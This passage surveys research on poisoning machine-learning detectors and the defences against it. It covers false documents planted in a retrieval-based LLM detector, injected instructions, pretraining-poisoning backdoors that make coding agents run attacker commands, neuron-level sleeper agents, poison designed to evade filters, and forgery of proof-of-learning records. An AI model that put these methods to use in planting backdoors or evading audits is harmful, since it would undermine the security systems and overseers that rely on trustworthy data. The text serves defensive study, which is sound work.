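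F-Secure also ran the second detector for three months on about 40,000 real updates a day, of which it rejected 20 to 80. The team investigated 20 computers that the detector had repeatedly flagged. They included five servers doing routine maintenance, four computers running rare but harmless software and two that hired testers were attacking. But the trial used a much less sensitive setting than the attack tests and included no poisoning, so Patel doesn't show that the detector could catch every attack while rejecting so few honest updates.

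### False documents that a detector consults

A detector based on a language model can look up past cases before it judges a new one, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who adds false cases to the collection it searches can influence its verdicts without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. For each network flow, the system retrieved the five most similar cases from a collection of 2,000 and asked the model to classify the flow. The attacker copied descriptions of real attacks, labelled them "Benign" and added them to the collection. The copies closely resembled new attacks of the same kind, so the system was likely to retrieve them when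 classifying those attacks.

The study measured the average F1 score across ten classes of traffic. Its defence moved a document down the search results if, for example, the document's label didn't fit its content.

| False documents, relative to the original collection | Number added | F1 score, no defence | F1 score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.0% | 27.4% |
| 1% | 20 | 26.5% | 27.0% |
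| 5% | 100 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 200 | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| 30% | 600 | 16.7% | 15.4% |

Adding one or two false documents had no effect, probably because the other retrieved cases outweighed them. The detector was poor to begin with (a conventional classifier made of decision trees scored 67.8% on the same flows), so the results may not apply to a language-model detector that works well.

The defence didn't help at the higher rates. Apurba and colleagues report that when the attacker added 600 documents, the system kept 57% of its clean score with the defence and 62% without it. They suggest that moving suspicious documents down the list can also push useful ones out of the top five.

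In another test, instructions hidden in a retrieved document changed the model's verdict at most 2.4% of the time when the model also read four other documents. When it read only the altered document, the attack succeeded 35% to 55% of the time. Retrieving several documents gives some protection, provided the attacker hasn't written most of them.

To plant false documents in the collection that a security system retrieves from, an attacker needs permission to add documents or influence over an outside source that the collection copies automatically. The false documents remain in the collection, so investigators can inspect them and use a log of what the system retrieved to link them to particular verdicts. An operator can stop them from affecting new decisions by deleting them, without retraining the model.

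### Poisoned datasets and altered models

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so deleting the data afterwards doesn't repair the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's research on this risk in coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The paper warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. The warning concerns post-training, the later stage that prepares a general model for particular work. A security team that builds a detector from a shared dataset or checkpoint relies on its suppliers in the same way, and a detector that can run commands during an investigation could do similar damage.

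A backdoor can also come from the much larger body of text that a model learns from first. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model from scratch, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the initial text made the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, run the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the agent behaved normally. The attack still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

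Scanning a downloaded model for malware wouldn't find a backdoor of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary scanners may catch, or teach the model a hidden behaviour, which adds no code.

Someone with write access to a finished model can tamper with it without touching the training data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Searching the training data for poison would not reveal this kind of tampering, but the researchers found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual changes in the weights.

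## Filtering, robust training and mathematical guarantees

A company often cannot tell which of its training examples came from an attacker. It can still sanitize the data before training by removing examples that look suspicious, or train the detector in a way that limits how much a few bad examples can change it. Many such defences have done well in tests, but often against attacks designed without any defence in mind.

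### What the filters look for

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on data with two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Four of the filters remove outliers, meaning examples that look unlike the rest:

- The distance filter calculates the average example of each class and removes examples that are far from the average of their own class.
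- The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages, because differences in that direction do most to separate the classes.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour.
- The SVD filter (short for singular value decomposition) finds the main patterns in the data, much like the PCA detector on the Abilene network, and removes examples that fit them badly.

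The fifth filter uses training loss, which measures how far a model's prediction is from an example's label. The defender trains a model on all the data, removes the examples with the highest loss and trains again. If an attacker labels one ordinary piece of spam as legitimate, the model will usually still predict spam because thousands of similar messages have the right label, so the mislabelled message will have a high loss.

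A defender who has a small set of trusted examples can also train a second model on them and look for cases where the two models disagree, as Spelter and colleagues did with network flows. RONI applies a related idea to one message at a time.

Other defences use a neural network's internal responses. When the network classifies a file, each of its units responds more or less strongly. The network may label both an ordinary harmless file and a file with a trigger "benign", but with different patterns of response. A defender can record the responses to every training file labelled benign and look for a separate cluster among them.

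| Defence | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|
| Removing outliers | Planted examples look unusual, and there are too few of them to change what looks normal |
| Removing high-loss examples | A model trained on the poisoned data still gets the planted examples wrong |
| Comparing with trusted data | The attacker has not reached the trusted set, and the attack affects examples like those in it |
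| Examining internal activity | The attack uses a trigger, and the network responds to it differently from ordinary features |

A successful backdoor breaks the second assumption, because the model has learned the planted examples and their loss is therefore low.

Filtering can be harder still when one class is much rarer than another, as is often true of security data, where real attacks may be a tiny share of all alerts. *RPP* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks on such unbalanced data succeed with fewer planted examples, and that existing detection methods find fewer of the poisoned examples and raise more false alarms. It proposes a detector that keeps its performance on unbalanced data.

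A company that obtains a finished model from a supplier may have no training data to filter. *PBP* (2024) describes a way to repair malware classifiers after training. The method cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 100% to almost 0% in tests that included the kind of backdoor Severi and colleagues built from harmless programs.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues then studied the attacker's side, allowing the attacker to add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, then used the remaining data to train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features.

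One of their datasets contained 4,137 Enron emails, so the attacker could add about 124 poisoned ones. These raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On 25,000 film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, error rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers designed each set of poison to evade all five filters, then tested it against each filter separately. They counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage whichever filter the defender used. Older published attacks all failed this test.

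The attack places many planted examples close together, which helps it get past two kinds of filter. Some filters check how close an example is to a few of its neighbours, and a strange message with five near-copies is close even to its fifth-closest neighbour. The copies also help against the loss filter, because a model that fits one of them fits them all, which lowers the total loss much more than fitting a single odd message would.

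Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier, an attacker who uses copies of two distinct poisoned examples, one in each class, can achieve anything they could with a more varied set of the same size. The proof assumes that the filter's boundaries stay fixed and have a simple (convex) shape. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

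The distance and slab filters are harder to fool in this way because 3% of the data can barely move the class averages. But this stability also lets the attacker calculate where a filter's boundary will be and look for the most harmful position inside it.

In a faster version of the attack, the researchers first chose a "decoy" model that would make many errors on new data but few on the training data. They then calculated which planted examples would make training produce that model. The decoy fits the planted examples well, so a filter that removes high-loss examples leaves them in.

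The distance filter still helped, because without it an attacker could have placed examples so far away that they changed the model almost arbitrarily. The slab and loss filters reduced the damage by a few percentage points on some datasets, and the other two filters made no difference to this attack. Increasing the penalty for complexity limits the effect of any single example, but it sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable.

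The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and chose the labels of the planted examples. A spammer who only sends mail has none of these advantages. Some of the poisoned emails might have looked odd to a person, because their word counts did not have to match any grammatical sentence, but that would matter little to a provider that receives too much mail for anyone to read. The results show what a well-informed attacker could do to a filtered dataset, and probably overstate what most spammers would achieve.

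### Training on simulated attacks

In adversarial training, unlike filtering, the defender adds simulated attacks to the training data so that the model learns to cope with them. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested this on five programs that learn to detect attacks on internet-of-things devices. The programs are online learners, which update as each record arrives.

In one attack, the researchers mislabelled a chosen share of the training records. The defence copied each incoming batch, corrupted the copy in the same way and trained the learner on both versions, so the defender had to know which attack to expect. The table gives each learner's F1 score without and with the defence.

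| Learner | No attack | 40% of records mislabelled | All records mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 → 0.550 | 0.259 → 0.409 | 0.006 → 0.661 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 → 0.124 | 0.391 → 0.191 | 0.049 → 0.904 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.914 → 0.914 | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.006 → 0.778 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 → 0.133 | 0.860 → 0.064 | 0.006 → 0.006 |

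The defence's best result, 0.904 against 0.049, came when every label was wrong. With 40% of the labels wrong, it helped only one of the five learners. With no attack, it ruined three of the five and badly weakened a fourth.

This is probably because the data, judging by the scores, had only two classes, so mislabelling a record twice restores its correct label. The defender's corrupted copies are therefore correct when all the incoming labels are wrong, but if the incoming labels are right, the defender poisons its own detector with mislabelled copies.

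With no attack and no defence, three of the learners were 94.2% accurate, with a precision of 88.8%. A program that gave the same answer every time would get almost exactly these figures if 94.2% of the records belonged to one class, so these learners may never have learned to distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

The second attack added random noise to the records and left the labels unchanged. All five undefended learners kept F1 scores above 0.9 even when every record was noisy, and the defence lowered all five scores, most of them only slightly. The study used one dataset and leaves repeated runs and significance tests to future work. Its results give little reason to use this form of adversarial training on a detector whose labels are mostly correct.

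### A ceiling on the damage

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead calculated the most damage any attack could do to a filtered dataset.

Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ more, all of which pass the filter. For any possible model $\theta$, define

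$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta; x,y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x,y)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $F$ is the set of examples the filter would accept, and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the size of the attack multiplied by the model's highest loss on any example that would pass the filter.

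No set of poisoned points can push the total loss of a model $\theta$, divided by $n$, above $U(\theta)$. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total, divided by $n$, can't exceed $U(\theta)$ either. Because losses are never negative, the same limit applies to its loss on the clean data alone. This holds for every $\theta$, so the defender searches for the one that gives the lowest limit.

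For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean mail, and no message that passes the filter can give it a loss above 2. If the attacker adds 3%, the ceiling is $0.03 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.09$. With the loss function Steinhardt and colleagues used, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of the clean mail can be misclassified.

They applied the method to two sets of images, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The error rate could not exceed 7% when the classifier distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, or 10% when it distinguished dogs from fish. The strongest attack they found produced an error rate of only 4%. These bounds hold under four conditions:

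1. **The poison cannot influence the filter.** The researchers gave the filter the true average of each class, which a real defender wouldn't know.
2. **The loss function is convex.** Training then reliably finds the best model. An attacker could otherwise steer it towards a poor one, so the bounds do not cover ordinary neural networks.
3. **New data resemble the clean training data.** The ceiling applies to the training data, and there have to be enough of them to predict performance on new examples.
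4. **The filter removes little useful clean data.** The calculation assumes that all the clean examples remain.

The first condition matters most in practice. When the filter calculated its averages from the poisoned data, the poison shifted those averages and the filter's boundary with them, so the same amount of poison raised error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. The researchers could still certify that both image datasets were safe with 5% poison or less.

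The bounds also depend heavily on the kind of data. On film reviews, an attack with 3% poison raised error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true averages. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, which gave the attacker many ways to get poison past the filter. Email also contains many different, mostly irrelevant words, so the low figures for images are weak evidence about spam filters. Steinhardt and colleagues intended the method for comparing designs in advance, since the calculation needs clean data that the operator of a live system probably doesn't have.

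### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a defence that doesn't have to identify the poison or assume anything about what it looks like. It limits how many models each example can reach:

1. Choose a number of groups, for example 250.
2. Calculate a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one group.
3. Train a separate model on each group.
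4. Give every new item to all 250 models, and let each one vote.
5. Return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender assigned examples to groups in order of arrival, one extra example near the start would move every later one into a different group and might change all the models. With a hash, adding or removing one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

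Suppose 180 models classify a file as malicious and 70 classify it as benign. In the worst case, each example that the attacker adds or removes switches one vote from "malicious" to "benign", which narrows the gap of 110 by two. After 55 such changes the vote is tied, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number.

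| Examples added or removed | Worst-case vote | If "malicious" wins ties | If "benign" wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 to 70 | Malicious | Malicious |
| 54 | 126 to 124 | Malicious | Malicious |
| 55 | 125 to 125 | Malicious | Benign |
| 56 | 124 to 126 | Benign | Benign |

The verdict is therefore safe against 55 changes if "malicious" has the lower number, and 54 if it doesn't. The general formula is

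$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner, $n_{c'}$ is the number for another class, and the last term adds 1 if that class would win a tie. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another that may belong to a different group. In this example, the verdict can withstand 27 altered examples.

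The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash, because the calculation assumes that every planted example lands where it does the most harm. In the image experiments, the hash was just the sum of the pixel values, so an attacker could easily steer an example into a chosen group.

The guarantee also applies to data that may already contain poison. A defender can count the votes and conclude that removing up to 55 planted examples would not have changed the verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that such guarantees cover backdoors too, provided the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training data.

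Training on the same group must also produce the same model every time. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed, so the order in which the data arrive has no effect. The guarantee does not cover an intruder who can alter the training program or the finished models.

### What the voting costs

Each model sees only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The fourth column gives the number of changes that at least half of all test images could withstand and still be classified correctly. The last column gives the number of models multiplied by the training time for each.

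| Data | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Total training time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 70% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 56% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 45% | None | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

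On the easy task, 1,200 models withstood hundreds of changes and still got 96% of the digits right. On the photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both accuracy and the size of the guarantee, because the models disagreed more. Training time is manageable because different computers can train different models at once, but running 250 models on every message might be harder for a busy mail server.

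Rare attacks are a particular problem for security. If a company has only 40 samples of a new ransomware family, at least 210 of the 250 models will train on none of them. Those models may vote "benign", and the guarantee would then apply to the wrong answer.

Voting also cannot protect against more changes to the training data than half the number of models. With 250 models, the limit is 125 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. Withstanding 10,000 false spam reports would take at least 20,000 models. The spammers who attacked Gmail submitted far more reports than such a limit allows.

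A provider could raise the limit by choosing its groups differently. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to connected data, provided that poisoning one item can affect only one group. By the same reasoning, a mail provider could assign all of an account's reports to one group. An attacker with 20 accounts could then change at most 20 votes, however many reports they filed. The guarantee would still fail against the 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found.

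There may be little room for a method fundamentally better than partitioning. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any learner can tolerate is roughly proportional to $N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $n$ is the number of clean examples needed to make accurate predictions. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

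### Stronger guarantees for narrower attacks

A defender can get a larger guarantee by assuming that the attacker changes only labels. Every model can then learn general features from the whole unlabelled dataset, and only the labels have to stay in separate groups. Using 1,000 models this way, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on the photographs, and for half of the test images, 392 wrong labels could not change the prediction. This method could suit a company worried about a dishonest labelling contractor, but not one that trains on files from strangers.

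Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improved the calculation by accounting for how many wrong labels it takes to reverse each model's vote. Vote counting alone assumes that one is enough, but many models take more. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and the winner also wins ties. An attacker has to reverse four votes to change the result, so vote counting guarantees it against three wrong labels. If reversing any one model takes at least 60 wrong labels, the attacker needs at least 240, so the result is safe against 239.

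In their tests on CIFAR-10, ten models withstood a median of 219 wrong labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 is higher, but it comes from a different type of model and a median calculated slightly differently. The new result therefore suggests that a defender may not need many models, but it is weaker evidence that protection has improved. A single model trained on all the data did even better in several tests and kept some guaranteed accuracy with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the dataset.

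These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, an idealization that real networks approach as they get wider. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a method that certifies standard training without modifying it. Computing time may limit its use, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method based on similar mathematics could handle only a few hundred training examples.

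Other researchers have extended guarantees to new kinds of attack and model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses training methods that limit the influence of each example, partly by adding random noise. Its guarantees can cover attacks that change both the training data and the item the model later classifies, as a backdoor requires. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides guarantees for language models, including an agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of its training data is poisoned. In one setting, its method certified more than 90% of outputs as valid against a poisoning budget of nine.

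Defenders may also be able to combine guarantees. *CBD* (2023) offers a certified method for detecting backdoors in finished models, which works best when the model has learned the trigger strongly. Weak backdoors are harder to detect but easier for robust training to defeat. Using both defenses might leave an attacker few options, though backdoors of medium strength could still escape both guarantees.

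### Counting planted examples

Security teams often describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which makes larger datasets seem safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether they are. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They compared the effects of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents.

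The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The planted behaviour was very narrow. The model produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

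The team did not test whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Zhang's more recent experiments with agents suggest that some backdoors can survive clean training, but those experiments used different models and a different planted behaviour.

A likely reason the number stays constant is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no evidence against what it learns from the poisoned documents. This also fits the team's fine-tuning experiments on chat models, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

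The next table shows what this could mean for a company that limits unverified data to 0.1% of its training set.

| Training examples | 250 planted examples as a share | Unverified examples that a 0.1% limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | 25 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 100,000 |

The limit would keep out an attack of this size on the smallest dataset but not on the other two. The figure of 250 comes from language models and one kind of backdoor, so an attack on a malware or network detector might need far fewer or far more planted examples.

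The percentage of training data that is planted is still a useful measure when honest data directly counteract the attack, such as when an attacker tries to shift an anomaly detector's average or a common word's score in a spam filter. The number of planted examples is a better measure for a backdoor with a rare trigger or an attack on a word that hardly anyone uses.

Guarantees based on voting are already expressed as a number of planted examples. To guarantee a verdict against 250 planted examples, a defender would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on about one five-hundredth of the data.

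## Records and proofs that data have not been changed

Filtering and robust training try to limit the harm from bad examples, wherever they came from. A company can also keep records that reveal whether anyone has altered its data since it collected them, and that connect each trained model to a particular dataset. An email provider could build such a record in five steps:

1. Sign each message on arrival. The mail server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content.
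2. Hash each training example, taking the message and its label together.
3. Combine the hashes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one value remains. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.
4. Enter the root in an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed.
5. After training, sign a statement that lists the root, the hash of the training program and the hash of the finished model.

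### One altered label among four messages

Hash functions such as SHA-256 turn a file of any size into 256 bits, but this example uses two-digit hashes to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the provider has four labelled messages with the hashes 12, 47, 63 and 85. It combines a left value $a$ with a right value $b$ by keeping the last two digits of $3a + 7b$. An intruder then changes the label on message 3 from "spam" to "legitimate", which changes the message's hash from 63 to 20.

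| Value | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Message 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Message 3 | 63 | 20 |
| Message 4 | 85 | 85 |
| Messages 1 and 2 combined | 65 | 65 |
| Messages 3 and 4 combined | 84 | 55 |
| Root | 83 | 80 |

The log still contains 83, so anyone who recomputes the root will see that something has changed. If the provider kept the whole tree, it can also find the altered message quickly. The left half still gives 65, so the change must be in the right half, and one more comparison shows that it is in message 3. With a million messages, the search would take about 20 comparisons.

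The tree also lets the provider prove that one message belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. To check message 3, an auditor needs only the message, its neighbour's hash (85) and the combined value for the other half (65). If the dataset held a million messages, checking one would take about 20 hashes.

With two-digit hashes, an intruder would need about a hundred tries to find a different alteration that leaves the root at 83. The same search is infeasible with a sound 256-bit hash.

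An intruder who can relabel a message can probably recompute the hash tree too, so the provider has to store the original root where the intruder can't change it. In a simple append-only log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and changing an old entry breaks every later link. Whoever runs the log could still rebuild all of it, so the provider can regularly send the latest entry to outsiders, who will notice if a later version of the log contradicts it.

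### What can still go wrong

| Step | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signing at the source | The key's holder signed this content | Someone stole the key, or controls the device that produced the data |
| Hashing | The example is the same as when the provider hashed it | Someone changed it earlier |
| Building the tree | The dataset is the same as when the provider computed the root | Someone left records out |
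| Logging the root | Nobody has replaced the root since | The log's operator gives different people different versions |
| Signing the statement about the model | The signer claims that this model came from this dataset | The signer is lying or mistaken |

A hash can only reveal changes made after it is computed. If the provider hashes the day's messages at midnight, an intruder who relabels one at noon leaves no trace in the tree. Hashing each message on arrival removes most of the time in which changes go undetected, but labels often come later, so the provider also has to sign and hash each labelling decision when somebody makes it.

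Omitted records are harder to detect than altered ones because every remaining hash is still correct. The mail server can number messages as it signs them, so a missing number reveals a deletion. This doesn't help if an attacker stops the server from receiving or signing a message.

The log limits the damage from a stolen key. If the provider knows that a thief took the key in June, it can still rely on signatures it logged in May. However, a signature cannot correct false data from the source. The attacker in Kravchik and Shabtai's water plant experiments controlled a level sensor, and such a sensor could put valid signatures on false readings.

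### A perfect record of false votes

Suppose a spammer uses 2,000 stolen accounts to vote "not spam" on the same campaign, and the provider signs and logs every vote before training a filter on them. A year later, every hash in the log will still match. The record is accurate, because those accounts did cast those votes, but the filter will have learned to deliver the spammer's mail.

The record would expose a different attack, in which an employee adds 2,000 votes to the database after the provider has logged the root. If the provider later identified the stolen accounts by clustering, it could also use the record to list every vote they had cast and every version of the filter trained on those votes. If it removed the votes, it would need to log the removal and a new root, because otherwise the cleaned dataset would look tampered with.

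### Proof-of-learning

The last step in the chain is the weakest because it relies on the developer's word. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes an integrity claim, which ties a model to its hash, from a provenance claim, which describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A third kind covers other properties, such as a test score. The signer makes all of these claims, and a valid signature doesn't make them true.

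An auditor could check a provenance claim by repeating the whole training run. This would take about as much computation as the original run, and the two runs usually wouldn't produce exactly the same model because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking a model's training by repeating only parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints of the model during training, along with a list of the examples used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the listed examples and compares the result with the later one. The method was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work that a developer had sent to other people's computers.

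Because of the hardware differences, the verifier has to accept a small error. One version of the test requires

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's two checkpoints, $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's result, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The fraction divides the gap between $W_i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ by the distance the model moved during that part of training. If the model moved 10 units and the results differ by 0.2, the error is 2%.

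Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, because it is hard to run training backwards from a finished model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks that avoid running training backwards by modifying the dataset, which the original security analysis allowed a forger to do. By adding carefully chosen noise to the examples, a forger can make each training step move the model in the direction they want, such as towards a stolen model.

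A forger can also choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the finished model, or reorder real examples to steer training, much as in the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that earlier forgeries were either impossible to reproduce or easy to block by changing the verifier's settings. It introduces forgeries that require less computation and work across different settings.

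### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which was to convince an auditor that a model came from one particular dataset. They took away the forger's freedom by making the dataset determine how training begins. The developer hashes every example $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ and computes a random seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

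$H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ means joining values end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses in order to run several experiments. The seed fixes both the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, and therefore both of these, so a forger can't adjust the data to suit a planned sequence of checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest that a hash tree may be the best way to build the seed, because the developer could then reveal only part of the data.

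The auditor also has to check that training followed that order. Language models do unusually well on text they have just learned from and gradually lose this advantage. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the researchers measured the effect as

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the model's error and the first term is its average error on text kept out of training. If the developer used an example between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, $M$ should usually jump at the sixth.

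The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and others used models with up to 1 billion. Testing 1% of the examples in this way added only 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The tests exposed records that joined two separate training runs, and records with invented checkpoints in between. They could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the declared data.

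Undeclared additions are a bigger problem, because an auditor can't test for examples nobody has disclosed. In one experiment, the developer secretly added 5% of text from a different source to one stretch of training. This made the model's parameters move suspiciously far, and retraining that stretch confirmed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses smaller additions and can't yet find inserted backdoors. It would probably miss the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested.

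The method needs the full dataset in advance to compute the seed. A filter that retrains every week on a large batch of mail could compute a new seed for each batch, but one that learns from each message as it arrives couldn't. The auditor also sees the training data and the model, which an email provider may have no right to share.

### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records a training run while it happens. For each update, the program hashes the batch of data and computes a short fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one in an append-only record. It also repeats a random sample of updates (1% in the experiments) to check that the declared data and training procedure produced the recorded result. An auditor can later check whether the developer used a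 particular example or left it out.

The method worked on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and needed 11% more memory. This overhead was lowest when several processors shared the training, because the program could do its work while they exchanged data.

If a developer cheats in $k$ updates and the program repeats each update with probability $p$, the chance that it repeats at least one dishonest update is

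$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated ($p = 0.01$), a developer who hides one undeclared document in each of 250 updates has a 92% chance of getting caught, but packing all 250 documents into two updates reduces that chance to 2%. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly through training, which makes them easier to detect. Repeating more updates would raise the chance of detection but require more computation.

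The program runs on the developer's own computer, so something has to stop the developer from forging its signatures. In the fast version, the signing code is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or modify it. That assumption is a much weaker basis for trust than the difficulty of breaking a hash function. They also describe a version that replaces the assumption with cryptographic proof, but it would be slower.

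### Trusted hardware

Some processors can protect a program from the person who operates the computer. The processor runs the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and hashes the program's code before it starts. It then signs the hash with a key that the operator can't extract. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets someone on another computer check which program is running.

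Before training, the protected program could hash the dataset and compare the result with the logged root. After training, it could include the root and the finished model's hash in a signed statement. An auditor would then have evidence from the processor that this program had produced that model from that dataset, and wouldn't need to see the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as faster than cryptographic proofs but notes that it requires trust in the chip's maker and in the isolation itself. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a false statement about any training run. The approach also protects the training program without checking whether it is well written.

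### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing the private data it used. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. A commitment fixes its contents, as a hash does, and also hides them. The developer then expresses training as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed dataset and model satisfy all of them.

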